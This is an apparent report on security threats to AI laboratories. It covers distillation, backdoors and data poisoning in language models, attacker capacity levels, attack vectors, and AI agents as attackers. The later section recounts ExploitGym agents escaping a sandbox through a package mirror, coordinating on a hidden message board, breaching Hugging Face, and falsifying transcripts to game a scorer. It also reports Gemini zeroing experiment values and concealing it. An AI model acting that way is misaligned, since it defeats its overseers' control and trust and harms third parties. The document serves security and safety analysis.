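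In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October it was accusing seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, with a peak of almost three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, which is a lot for a person but not obviously too many for a coding agent. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

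The main target was the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what to say.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from the companies that say they are victims or from their government. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Moonshot, one of the five, has denied developing its models this way. In October, press reports accused it and DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that these reports rest largely on anonymous sources and companies' statements, that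 nobody has independently published logs or training data to confirm them, and that similar outputs alone do not prove copying.

Defences can make distillation slower and more expensive. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic says its new measures cut extraction by 90 to 99 per cent, but also block some legitimate requests and lose it significant revenue. Anthropic still expects a permanent cycle of evasion and new defences. If a 90 per cent cut applied evenly to a campaign of three million exchanges a day, the remaining 300,000 a day would still exceed February's total within two months. The rival can also switch to another provider. IBTimes UK cites sources who claim that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI.

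### Integrity: when nothing is missing

Integrity needs its own analysis because an altered asset may look normal while it harms its owner, whereas a stolen one still works for its owner. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. Subversion ranges from a general political bias, which repeated questioning can reveal, to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The most serious form would be a secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker in many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this but may soon be able to.

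An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and may need to poison very little of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a training set of a billion documents, that would be one in four million. An outsider can try this by publishing poisoned text and hoping that a lab collects it, as a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did with code repositories that DeepSeek used. Poisoning the data used later in training usually requires an insider, who can also study the filters. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, even an AI judge given an exact description of the attack failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

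The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that they are, but *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in about 800 models and found no consistent pattern with size. Its strongest trigger for overcoming refusals worked 82 per cent of the time on a model with 8 billion parameters and 40 per cent on one with 70 billion. However, the study added the backdoors to finished models, so its results provide little evidence about poisoning in the first phase of training.

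The main question was whether a defender could find the trigger if they could read the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The simplest search was the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated searches never found it.

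Even this partial success overstates what a defender could do, because the experimenters had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, which is feasible, but the same tokens can form almost 14 trillion three-token phrases. One type of backdoor in the study had no trigger phrase and made the model hostile whenever a particular person came up.

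The search also raised false alarms, since many ordinary tokens can make a weakly protected model misbehave. Hughes and colleagues therefore measured σ₁, the strength of the link between the input and the weights that produce a behaviour such as refusal, and calculated a ratio for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c ÷ σ₁ without c

Planted triggers tend to weaken this link because they make the model's computation bypass the refusal mechanism. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

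General tests of ability are a poor substitute for this kind of search. On four such tests, the average scores of altered models stayed within about 2.5 per cent of those of clean models. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10 per cent, but a defender can notice this only by comparing the model with a clean one. An AI lab is better placed to do so than an outside auditor because it has its own earlier checkpoints. Questioning the model may not help much either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such audits were ineffective against a narrowly defined planted loyalty.

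Research results are another target. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, replaced values the experiment depended on with zeros, and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly. A laboratory misled in this way could abandon a good method or spend months on a bad one, even though no files are missing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests for such behaviour with 297 scenarios in which models act as research agents inside AI companies.

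It is hard to say how often anyone has sabotaged a real laboratory. Banerjee knows of few successful sabotage operations in any field, but notes that nobody hears about the most successful ones. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that labs are safe, though no evidence that sabotage is common.

### Ranking the assets

The table gives a worst plausible loss for each asset under each security aim.

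| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An adversary runs an unreleased model without safeguards | A poisoned model enters service unnoticed | The lab loses every good copy and must train again |
| Algorithmic insights | A well-funded rival gains years of progress | False results misdirect research | Key staff leave and nobody can reproduce a method |
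| Training data and environments | A rival obtains the private data and tasks | The next model learns a hidden behaviour | Training stops while the lab rebuilds them |
| Code and build systems | Many insights leave in one download | A malicious change reaches every job | Nobody can build or repair software |
| Credentials and signing keys | An intruder reads other assets as a trusted employee | An intruder signs a poisoned model as genuine | The lab has to revoke its keys and locks itself out |
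| Computing capacity | An eavesdropper reads weights while processors use them | Processors return wrong results | A major training run stops for months |
| Model outputs | A rival distils the model | Customers act on altered answers | Customers and staff lose the service |

Which assets matter most depends on how the laboratory creates value. If it mainly sells access to a public model, weight theft, distillation and outages threaten its income most directly. Research errors matter too, but competitors and customers will help expose a model that performs badly.

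Thiergart and colleagues design their standard mainly for a laboratory that is approaching fully automated AI research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling it. Distillation by customers becomes a lower priority because outsiders can't query the model. The model's outputs remain sensitive, but now because they include research findings, and an internal log can contain more insights than a researcher's laptop. Computing capacity becomes more important because the pace of research depends on how many copies of the model the lab can run.

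The weights become more valuable as well. Whoever steals them gets a research workforce that can produce new insights, which largely removes the distinction between immediate use and a generative advantage. The thief still needs a great many processors to run it, so this change benefits states and large companies much more than criminals.

Integrity probably becomes the most important property to protect. When each model helps build the next, a hidden flaw can pass from one generation to another, and there are no customers to notice it. Automated research also undermines compartmentalization, because a model that works on every project is like a researcher who belongs to all four compartments. The lab can confine separate copies to separate projects, but then no copy can combine what the others have learned.

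## Who might attack an AI lab, and by what routes?

Potential attackers range from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services, and a defence that stops a hobbyist may barely delay an intelligence service. RAND (2024) sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, skill, time, money and prior access behind them.

| Capacity | People and skill | Time | Budget up to | What they start with | Typical case |
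|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | A professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | A criminal syndicate |
| OC3 (insider) | One employee, usually with less expertise | Not specified | Far less | Access to sensitive systems | A disgruntled researcher |
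| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, such as legal cover | An intelligence agency's standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | A leading state's top priority |

The scale rates individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A skilled criminal group that attacks companies at random runs OC2 operations, because it puts little effort into each target. A laboratory can therefore face a stronger attack from an existing adversary. If its models become more valuable, a state that used to spend $10 million on attacking it may decide to spend $1 billion.

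Public figures on state spending fit this pattern. RAND cites a 2020 US defence budget for cyber operations of at least $3.7 billion, which would fund 370 operations at OC4's limit but fewer than four at OC5's. Estimates of North Korea's annual cyber spending range from $400 million to $800 million, so a single OC5 operation could use the country's entire cyber budget for 15 to 30 months.

The dollar figures are less useful for working out what a state can afford. A state that has already developed a way to run code through the Chrome browser can reuse it at little extra cost, so an analyst who prices it at $500,000 might underestimate how many attackers would use it. OC4's budget comes to only $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would leave little for tools after salaries. That budget makes sense only if the attacker already owns most of what it needs.

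### Why insiders are in OC3

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, either on their own initiative or because an attacker makes them. Many insiders would belong in OC1 by money and technical skill, but RAND puts them in OC3 because robust protection against them costs about as much as it does against a criminal syndicate.

The security measures needed against a gang only partly overlap with those needed against a researcher who already has a password. Fast software updates, for example, help keep out the gang but do little about the researcher. A lab that has adopted half the measures for OC3 might therefore have good protection against one and almost none against the other.

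The grouping also affects RAND's ratings of how feasible each attack is, because each OC3 rating describes whichever member of the group is best at that attack. Together, the ratings describe a composite attacker with a syndicate's hacking skills and a senior researcher's access. Neither has all these abilities alone, though a syndicate could form such a partnership by bribing a researcher.

Insiders are a risk even to a lab that has only just put basic security in place, though the order of the scale can suggest that they are a problem for later. RAND's benchmark for resisting OC2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, but RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab would do better to treat insiders and criminal groups as separate adversaries from the start, and to work out what a person in each role could already copy or change.

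### What attackers want

An attacker's motive determines which asset they go after and whether they need to stay hidden. A thief who wants money needs something a buyer will pay for, and should give up if the theft costs more than the sale would bring in. A state trying to catch up with a rival may continue long after that point, because the capability is worth more to it than the sale price.

An attacker who wants to sabotage a rival lab doesn't need to take anything out of it, so limits on outgoing traffic can hinder theft without preventing sabotage.

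Coercion works only if the victim knows about it. A criminal can demand payment by threatening to publish stolen code or by keeping a cluster out of use. A state can also pressure individual employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker persuades someone to do a small, apparently harmless favour, then tells them it was a serious offence and threatens to report them. An investor can pressure the whole lab if the lab has come to depend on the investor's money.

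Someone who attacks a lab in protest may want the public to know about it. An employee who believes that a lab is hiding a danger, or that its models should belong to the public, could release documents or weights openly. Logs that identify the leaker will not deter someone who plans to admit the leak publicly. States can also make use of ideology, as Cuba did when it recruited the American intelligence analyst Ana Montes because of her political views.

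Even after an attack, the motive can be hard to establish, as the best-documented theft from an AI company shows.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had legitimate access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the original indictment alleged that he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors later counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The reported material did not include model weights.

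Meanwhile, the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026) reports, Ding was secretly working with two technology companies in Beijing. He became chief executive of one and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. Less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

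In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

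Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though the same judge described it as systematic and brazen at sentencing. Over nearly a year, Ding took more than 1,000 files from a company that had invested heavily in security, without a team or specialised tools. A lab therefore can't assume that an insider has to be sophisticated to steal from it. Its defences also shouldn't depend on guessing whom an insider works for, since an 11-day trial did not settle that question to the judge's satisfaction.

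### Intruders, false employees and suppliers

A breach at OpenAI became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an internal forum in early 2023. Employees discussed the company's technology there, and the hacker took details of its designs but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The case shows how an attacker can steal algorithmic insights without access to the model weights.

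North Korea has placed workers inside foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that such workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. At one of them, a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment, a person overseas gained access to export-controlled technical data through the scheme. RAND calls deliberately placing job candidates costly but highly effective. The North Korean version is cheaper than that suggests, because the victim pays the attacker a salary. No public case shows one of these workers reaching a frontier lab, but a lab that hires remotely has the same weakness.

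Attackers can also reach a lab through software and services it buys or downloads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an early example from December 2022, when someone substituted a malicious package for a component of PyTorch, a library on which much AI research depends, and used it to take data from the machines that installed it. More recent compromises have reached AI companies in different ways:

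- In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker took names and email addresses of some of those developers. OpenAI said that its own systems were unaffected and stopped using Mixpanel.
- In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular library for web requests. An automated OpenAI process that signs its Mac applications downloaded one. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had obtained the signing certificate, but replaced it as a precaution.
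- In the same month, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to different AI models. Mercor, which supplies AI labs with training data from human experts, said that the compromise had affected it.

The Axios case was the most serious warning for a lab's infrastructure, because the download happened where a signing key was in use. The Mercor case exposed a different weakness. A lab can guard its private training data carefully while a contractor holds another copy.

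### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had identified no confirmed theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. None of the 2026 cases described above involved one either.

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases, somebody passed on a copy that the developer had chosen to share.

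It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of confirmed thefts is. A thief can copy weights without removing the original, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. But someone who stole weights to sell or publish them would probably attract attention, so the lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence against thefts by criminals and protesters than against thefts by states.

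### Nine categories of attack vector

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 vectors for stealing weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for obtaining insights. Both use the same nine categories. The weights study included a vector if it had succeeded in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to non-public uses.

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights | A plain example |
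|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | A laptop that missed an update runs an attacker's program |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | A visitor reads a password on a sticky note |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | 2 | A forged certificate makes a false server look genuine |
| Bypassing the access-control system | 3 | 2 | Someone leaves a database open by mistake |
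| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | A coding assistant shows one team another team's secret method |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | A hidden microphone records a research meeting |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | A passenger reads a researcher's screen on a train |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | 4 | A software update arrives with malicious code inside |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | A friendly stranger at a conference draws out an unpublished idea |

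Several of these examples are more plausible than they sound. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which went undiscovered until 1952. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers tried to see sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts.

The first four categories are the core of ordinary digital security. Together they contain 15 vectors for weights and 10 for insights, while surveillance, physical access and human intelligence together contain 15 for weights and 25 for insights. The pattern differs because a microphone can pick up an insight being discussed, but can't capture a terabyte of weights.

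The totals mean little because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six of their 44 vectors as new and the other 38 as inherited, yet the two lists do not match one for one. Seduction appears only in the second list, and password guessing only in the first. Neither list is complete. The labels the researchers used to sort their notes from expert discussions included attacks by autonomous agents and a misaligned AI that removes data, but neither became a separate vector.

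### How vectors form a path

Suppose a state wants a lab's model weights. It might break into a company that maintains the lab's monitoring software, use that company's connection to obtain an engineer's credentials, find a poorly protected checkpoint, and move the file out over months. This path uses vectors from four categories, and the attack fails if any step fails, so an attack tree would represent it as an AND node.

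Some attackers have reached their targets through other companies. The US Office of Personnel Management lost data after someone stole credentials from one of its subcontractors. The attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies and attacked five vendors before they reached their target.

If each of the four steps has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the whole path succeeds about 6 per cent of the time:

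0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

That looks reassuring, but an attacker who fails with one technique can often try another. With two independent techniques for every step, the chance of completing a step rises to 75 per cent, and the chance of completing the path rises fivefold:

(1 − 0.5²)⁴ ≈ 32%

Separate attackers also add to the risk. If ten independent operations each have a 6 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46 per cent. A lab that closes only one route at each step may therefore reduce its risk less than it expects.

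The lab gains much more by finding a step where the attacker has no good alternatives. Suppose the lab limits how fast any data leaves weight storage, and this cuts the attacker's chance of completing the final step to 1 per cent, whichever technique they choose. Even with two techniques for each of the first three steps, the whole path then succeeds only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The same reasoning led to the redesign of the package mirror.

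The calculation is much less favourable to the lab when the attack path is short. Ding already had access to the files, so he only had to get them out. Someone who persuades a researcher to explain a training method over dinner needs only that one step, so the lab has no later chance to stop them.

### How the experts rated the vectors

RAND based its 2024 ratings on input from 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from frontier AI companies. The researchers asked for feasibility scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high), showed the experts tentative results, and revised them after comments and workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The final scores are a rounded "center of mass" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. The researchers discarded claims that contradicted documented attacks.

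Each score estimates whether one operation could carry out one attack against an average technology company with commonly available defences. It also accounts for whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk. Eight vectors scored the minimum for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so they matter only to a lab that wants to resist states.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, the participants filled in worksheets on attacks and defences. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. The researchers combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the perceived strength of attackers and defences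 to find levels of security that were too weak or too strict.

The experts judged several vectors feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed credentials, configuration mistakes, deception of staff, former employees who pass on what they know, and compromised software packages. All of them depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it requires physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

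Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, the gathering of information from people, as the most important threat. Much of their concern was about staff who reveal too much by accident, in a conference talk or a casual conversation. AI researchers may not know which details are secret, and their profession rewards them for discussing their work. This suggests that a lab should tell researchers exactly which results they may discuss, since a general warning to be careful leaves them to guess.

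### What the ratings can and cannot tell a lab

Turning yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale changes what the scale measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not give a formula in their account of the method, but a simple conversion would be:

score = 1 + 4p

Here p is the share of experts who answered yes. An attack that everyone considers feasible gets a 5, whether they expect it to work nine times in ten or once in ten. The score would therefore measure how far the experts agree that an attack is possible, not how likely it is to succeed.

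Twenty people are also too few to distinguish between vectors with similar scores. If half of 20 experts say yes, the usual margin of error for a random sample is about 22 percentage points either way, or 0.9 points on the five-point scale. A vector that scores 3.4 may be no more feasible than one that scores 2.8. These experts were also not a random sample. The list of participants' expertise includes three people for human intelligence attacks but only one each for AI research and supply-chain attacks.

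A threat assessment can depend on which experts take part. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether some advanced physical defences were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential. The intelligence specialists may know about attacks that the others have never seen, or they may be applying standards meant for embassies to companies. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the evidence is secret.

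The published method also has gaps. The study describes yes-or-no judgements in one chapter and expert feasibility ratings from 1 to 5 in another. For the full scores, it refers readers to an appendix whose listed subject is compartmentalisation. These gaps make individual ratings hard to check, but they matter less for the broad finding about human routes. The 2024 experts also agreed that insiders were a significant risk, although they disagreed widely about how feasible many human intelligence attacks were.

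A lab can use the ratings to notice a vector it has neglected. It should not multiply them to get the probability of a complete attack, because a score of 4 is not an 80 per cent chance. The scores are also for an average company, and a lab with unusually strong network security but few precautions at conferences has different weak points.

### When attackers can buy labour

RAND's scale measures an attacker's people and money separately. That works if skilled people are scarce and an amateur with $1,000 cannot hire a team. AI agents weaken this assumption because they let an attacker buy work without hiring people.

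Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people intervened at only a few important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated some results, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so people still had to check its results.

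Stronger evidence came in April 2026, when UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete them all, and did so in three of ten attempts. At that success rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

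The simulation had no active defenders, and alerts carried no penalty. It was therefore an easier target than a well-run laboratory, though perhaps about as hard as the average company in RAND's ratings. Anthropic had also restricted access to the model, so an ordinary criminal could not pay to use it. That protection lasts only until a comparable model is widely available.

AI labour could disrupt the scale if it became cheap enough for attackers at one level to afford as much labour as those at the next level up. Dividing the lower level's budget by the higher level's total hours gives a rough estimate of the hourly price at which this would happen. The estimate assumes that OC2 means 160 hours of work, that OC3's ten people each work 500 hours, that OC4's 100 people each work 2,000 hours, and that OC5's 1,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year for three years.

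| Labour to be replaced | Hours | Budget of the capacity below | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 160 | $1,000 | $6.25 |
| OC3 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $2.00 |
| OC4 | 200,000 | $1 million | $5.00 |
| OC5 | 6 million | $10 million | $1.67 |

These prices are for work as good as the human experts' and include the cost of failed attempts. They are far below a security professional's wages, but software may be able to do the work at that price. The lower part of the scale is more vulnerable to this change, because OC1 and OC2 differ mainly in one person's skill and time.

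The upper part should hold up better. Criminals who spend money on AI agents do not thereby get legal protection, access to a country's communications cables or a spy who joined the company five years ago. States can also buy AI labour and combine it with these advantages, so criminals may become more capable without catching up with states.

AI also affects the human routes. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the jobs. Some appeared unable to program or write professional English without it. Such a scheme once needed trained engineers, so a rating that treats placing candidates as expensive is probably out of date.

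The five capacities are still useful shorthand for how determined and well connected an attacker is, but the 2024 headcounts are no longer a safe estimate of how much work an attacker can do. A lab that uses the scale should write down what it assumes an hour of competent AI hacking costs and which models attackers can obtain. When either assumption changes, the lab should first reconsider the ratings for OC1 to OC3, particularly for exposed credentials and unpatched software, where an AI agent can cheaply try many targets.

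## What changes when the lab's own AI models can attack?

The attackers described so far either start outside the laboratory or work for it. A model being trained or tested runs on the laboratory's own processors and holds passwords or keys the laboratory gave it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had recruited them, and they were apparently trying to get a good score.

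### Why a model fits none of the usual classes

A model that attacks its own laboratory most closely resembles an insider. An agent can misuse its access to a package mirror much as Linwei Ding misused his access to Google's files. Background checks and the threat of prison restrain some employees but not a model. Unlike an employer with its staff, however, the laboratory can read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts), rerun the same situation with different instructions, and shut down every copy.

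RAND's scale is not much help in placing such an attacker. The July attack involved about 700 agents, which is between the 100 people of an OC4 operation and the 1,000 of OC5, but it lasted about two and a half days, closer to the several days that RAND allows an OC1 amateur. The agents had no budget of their own because OpenAI supplied the computing power.

The number of copies also makes rare behaviour likely to appear. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would try to get around a boundary, and that each decides independently. A laboratory that launches 20,000 agents then has an 86 per cent chance that at least one will try:

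1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the laboratory had tested 300 copies beforehand, it would have had only a 3 per cent chance of seeing the problem.

Finally, a model can do harm without intending to. Unlike RAND's lists of attack vectors, the draft SL5 standard covers misaligned models, meaning ones that behave in ways their developer did not intend. Young and Leveson's method also works well here because it starts from the loss, and Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether or not the agents meant it harm.

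### What OpenAI's test environment was for

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI therefore relied on isolation to keep the models from harming anyone.

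Each run had its own container, an environment that separates programs sharing a machine. OpenAI designed the network rules to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited sites and show which agent had done what.

The agents still needed software packages, which they got from an internal mirror running JFrog Artifactory. Many workloads logged in to the mirror with the same credential. The mirror could reach the internet but the containers could not, as in the simplified example earlier.

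In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated", which was true of direct connections. When one agent tried to reach the internet on 9 July, the network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then got out through the mirror.

### The warnings

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the mirror, leaving a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent left a note on the mirror asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents began to find such notes and add their own, using the mirror as a message board.

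By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

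The agents used the mirror so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alarm the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. However, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not see the message board's significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

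By 8 July, agents had built a new message board on the mirror by a different method and were using another, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July by exploiting weaknesses in its systems and using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

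OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only while investigating a different problem. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with the mirror, and responders found that agents were taking control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones.

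OpenAI's first account emphasised that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The detailed chronology fits neither version well. OpenAI's tools did raise an alarm, but it came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and concerned different activity. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two.

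### What the agents were trying to do

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

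Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. They attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken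 about how the test was scored.

An analyst who had asked what a thief would want from the test environment might have locked up the answers and wrongly felt safe, since the agents already had them.

Training had also encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and used them to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the relevant training runs progressed.

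The scoring of the July test gave the agents no reason to stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article of 16 October, reports an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. An agent that admitted failure got the same failing score as one caught cheating. If success is worth 1, an honest failure 0 and getting caught costs c, then an attempt to cheat that works with probability p has an expected value of:

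p − (1 − p)c

When the penalty c is zero, cheating beats an honest failure however small its chance of success p is. When c is 1, cheating is better only if it works more than half the time. But a penalty also gives agents more reason to hide the evidence, which these agents were already trying to do. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

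The independent findings also have limits. The investigators did not have every message, and they let OpenAI redact non-public information. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. They did not examine the May warnings or OpenAI's response, so the chronology of both comes only from OpenAI.

### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI published revised assumptions for itself and other organisations. The table sets three of them beside the assumptions they replace.

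| Earlier assumption | What happened | Revised assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model act separately | About 1,200 agents exchanged findings on one board | Agents can share discoveries and build on one another's progress |
| An internal service is a safe intermediary | Agents took over the mirror and reached the internet through it | Any workload, service or machine may fall to an attack, including through an unknown flaw |
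| An attack needs human direction | Agents set goals, assigned work and carried it out | An operation can continue without people and beyond the limits of human attention |

The first assumption mattered most. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of solving any given step. If the agents work alone, one of them has to solve all four, and the chance that any agent does so is about one in 100,000:

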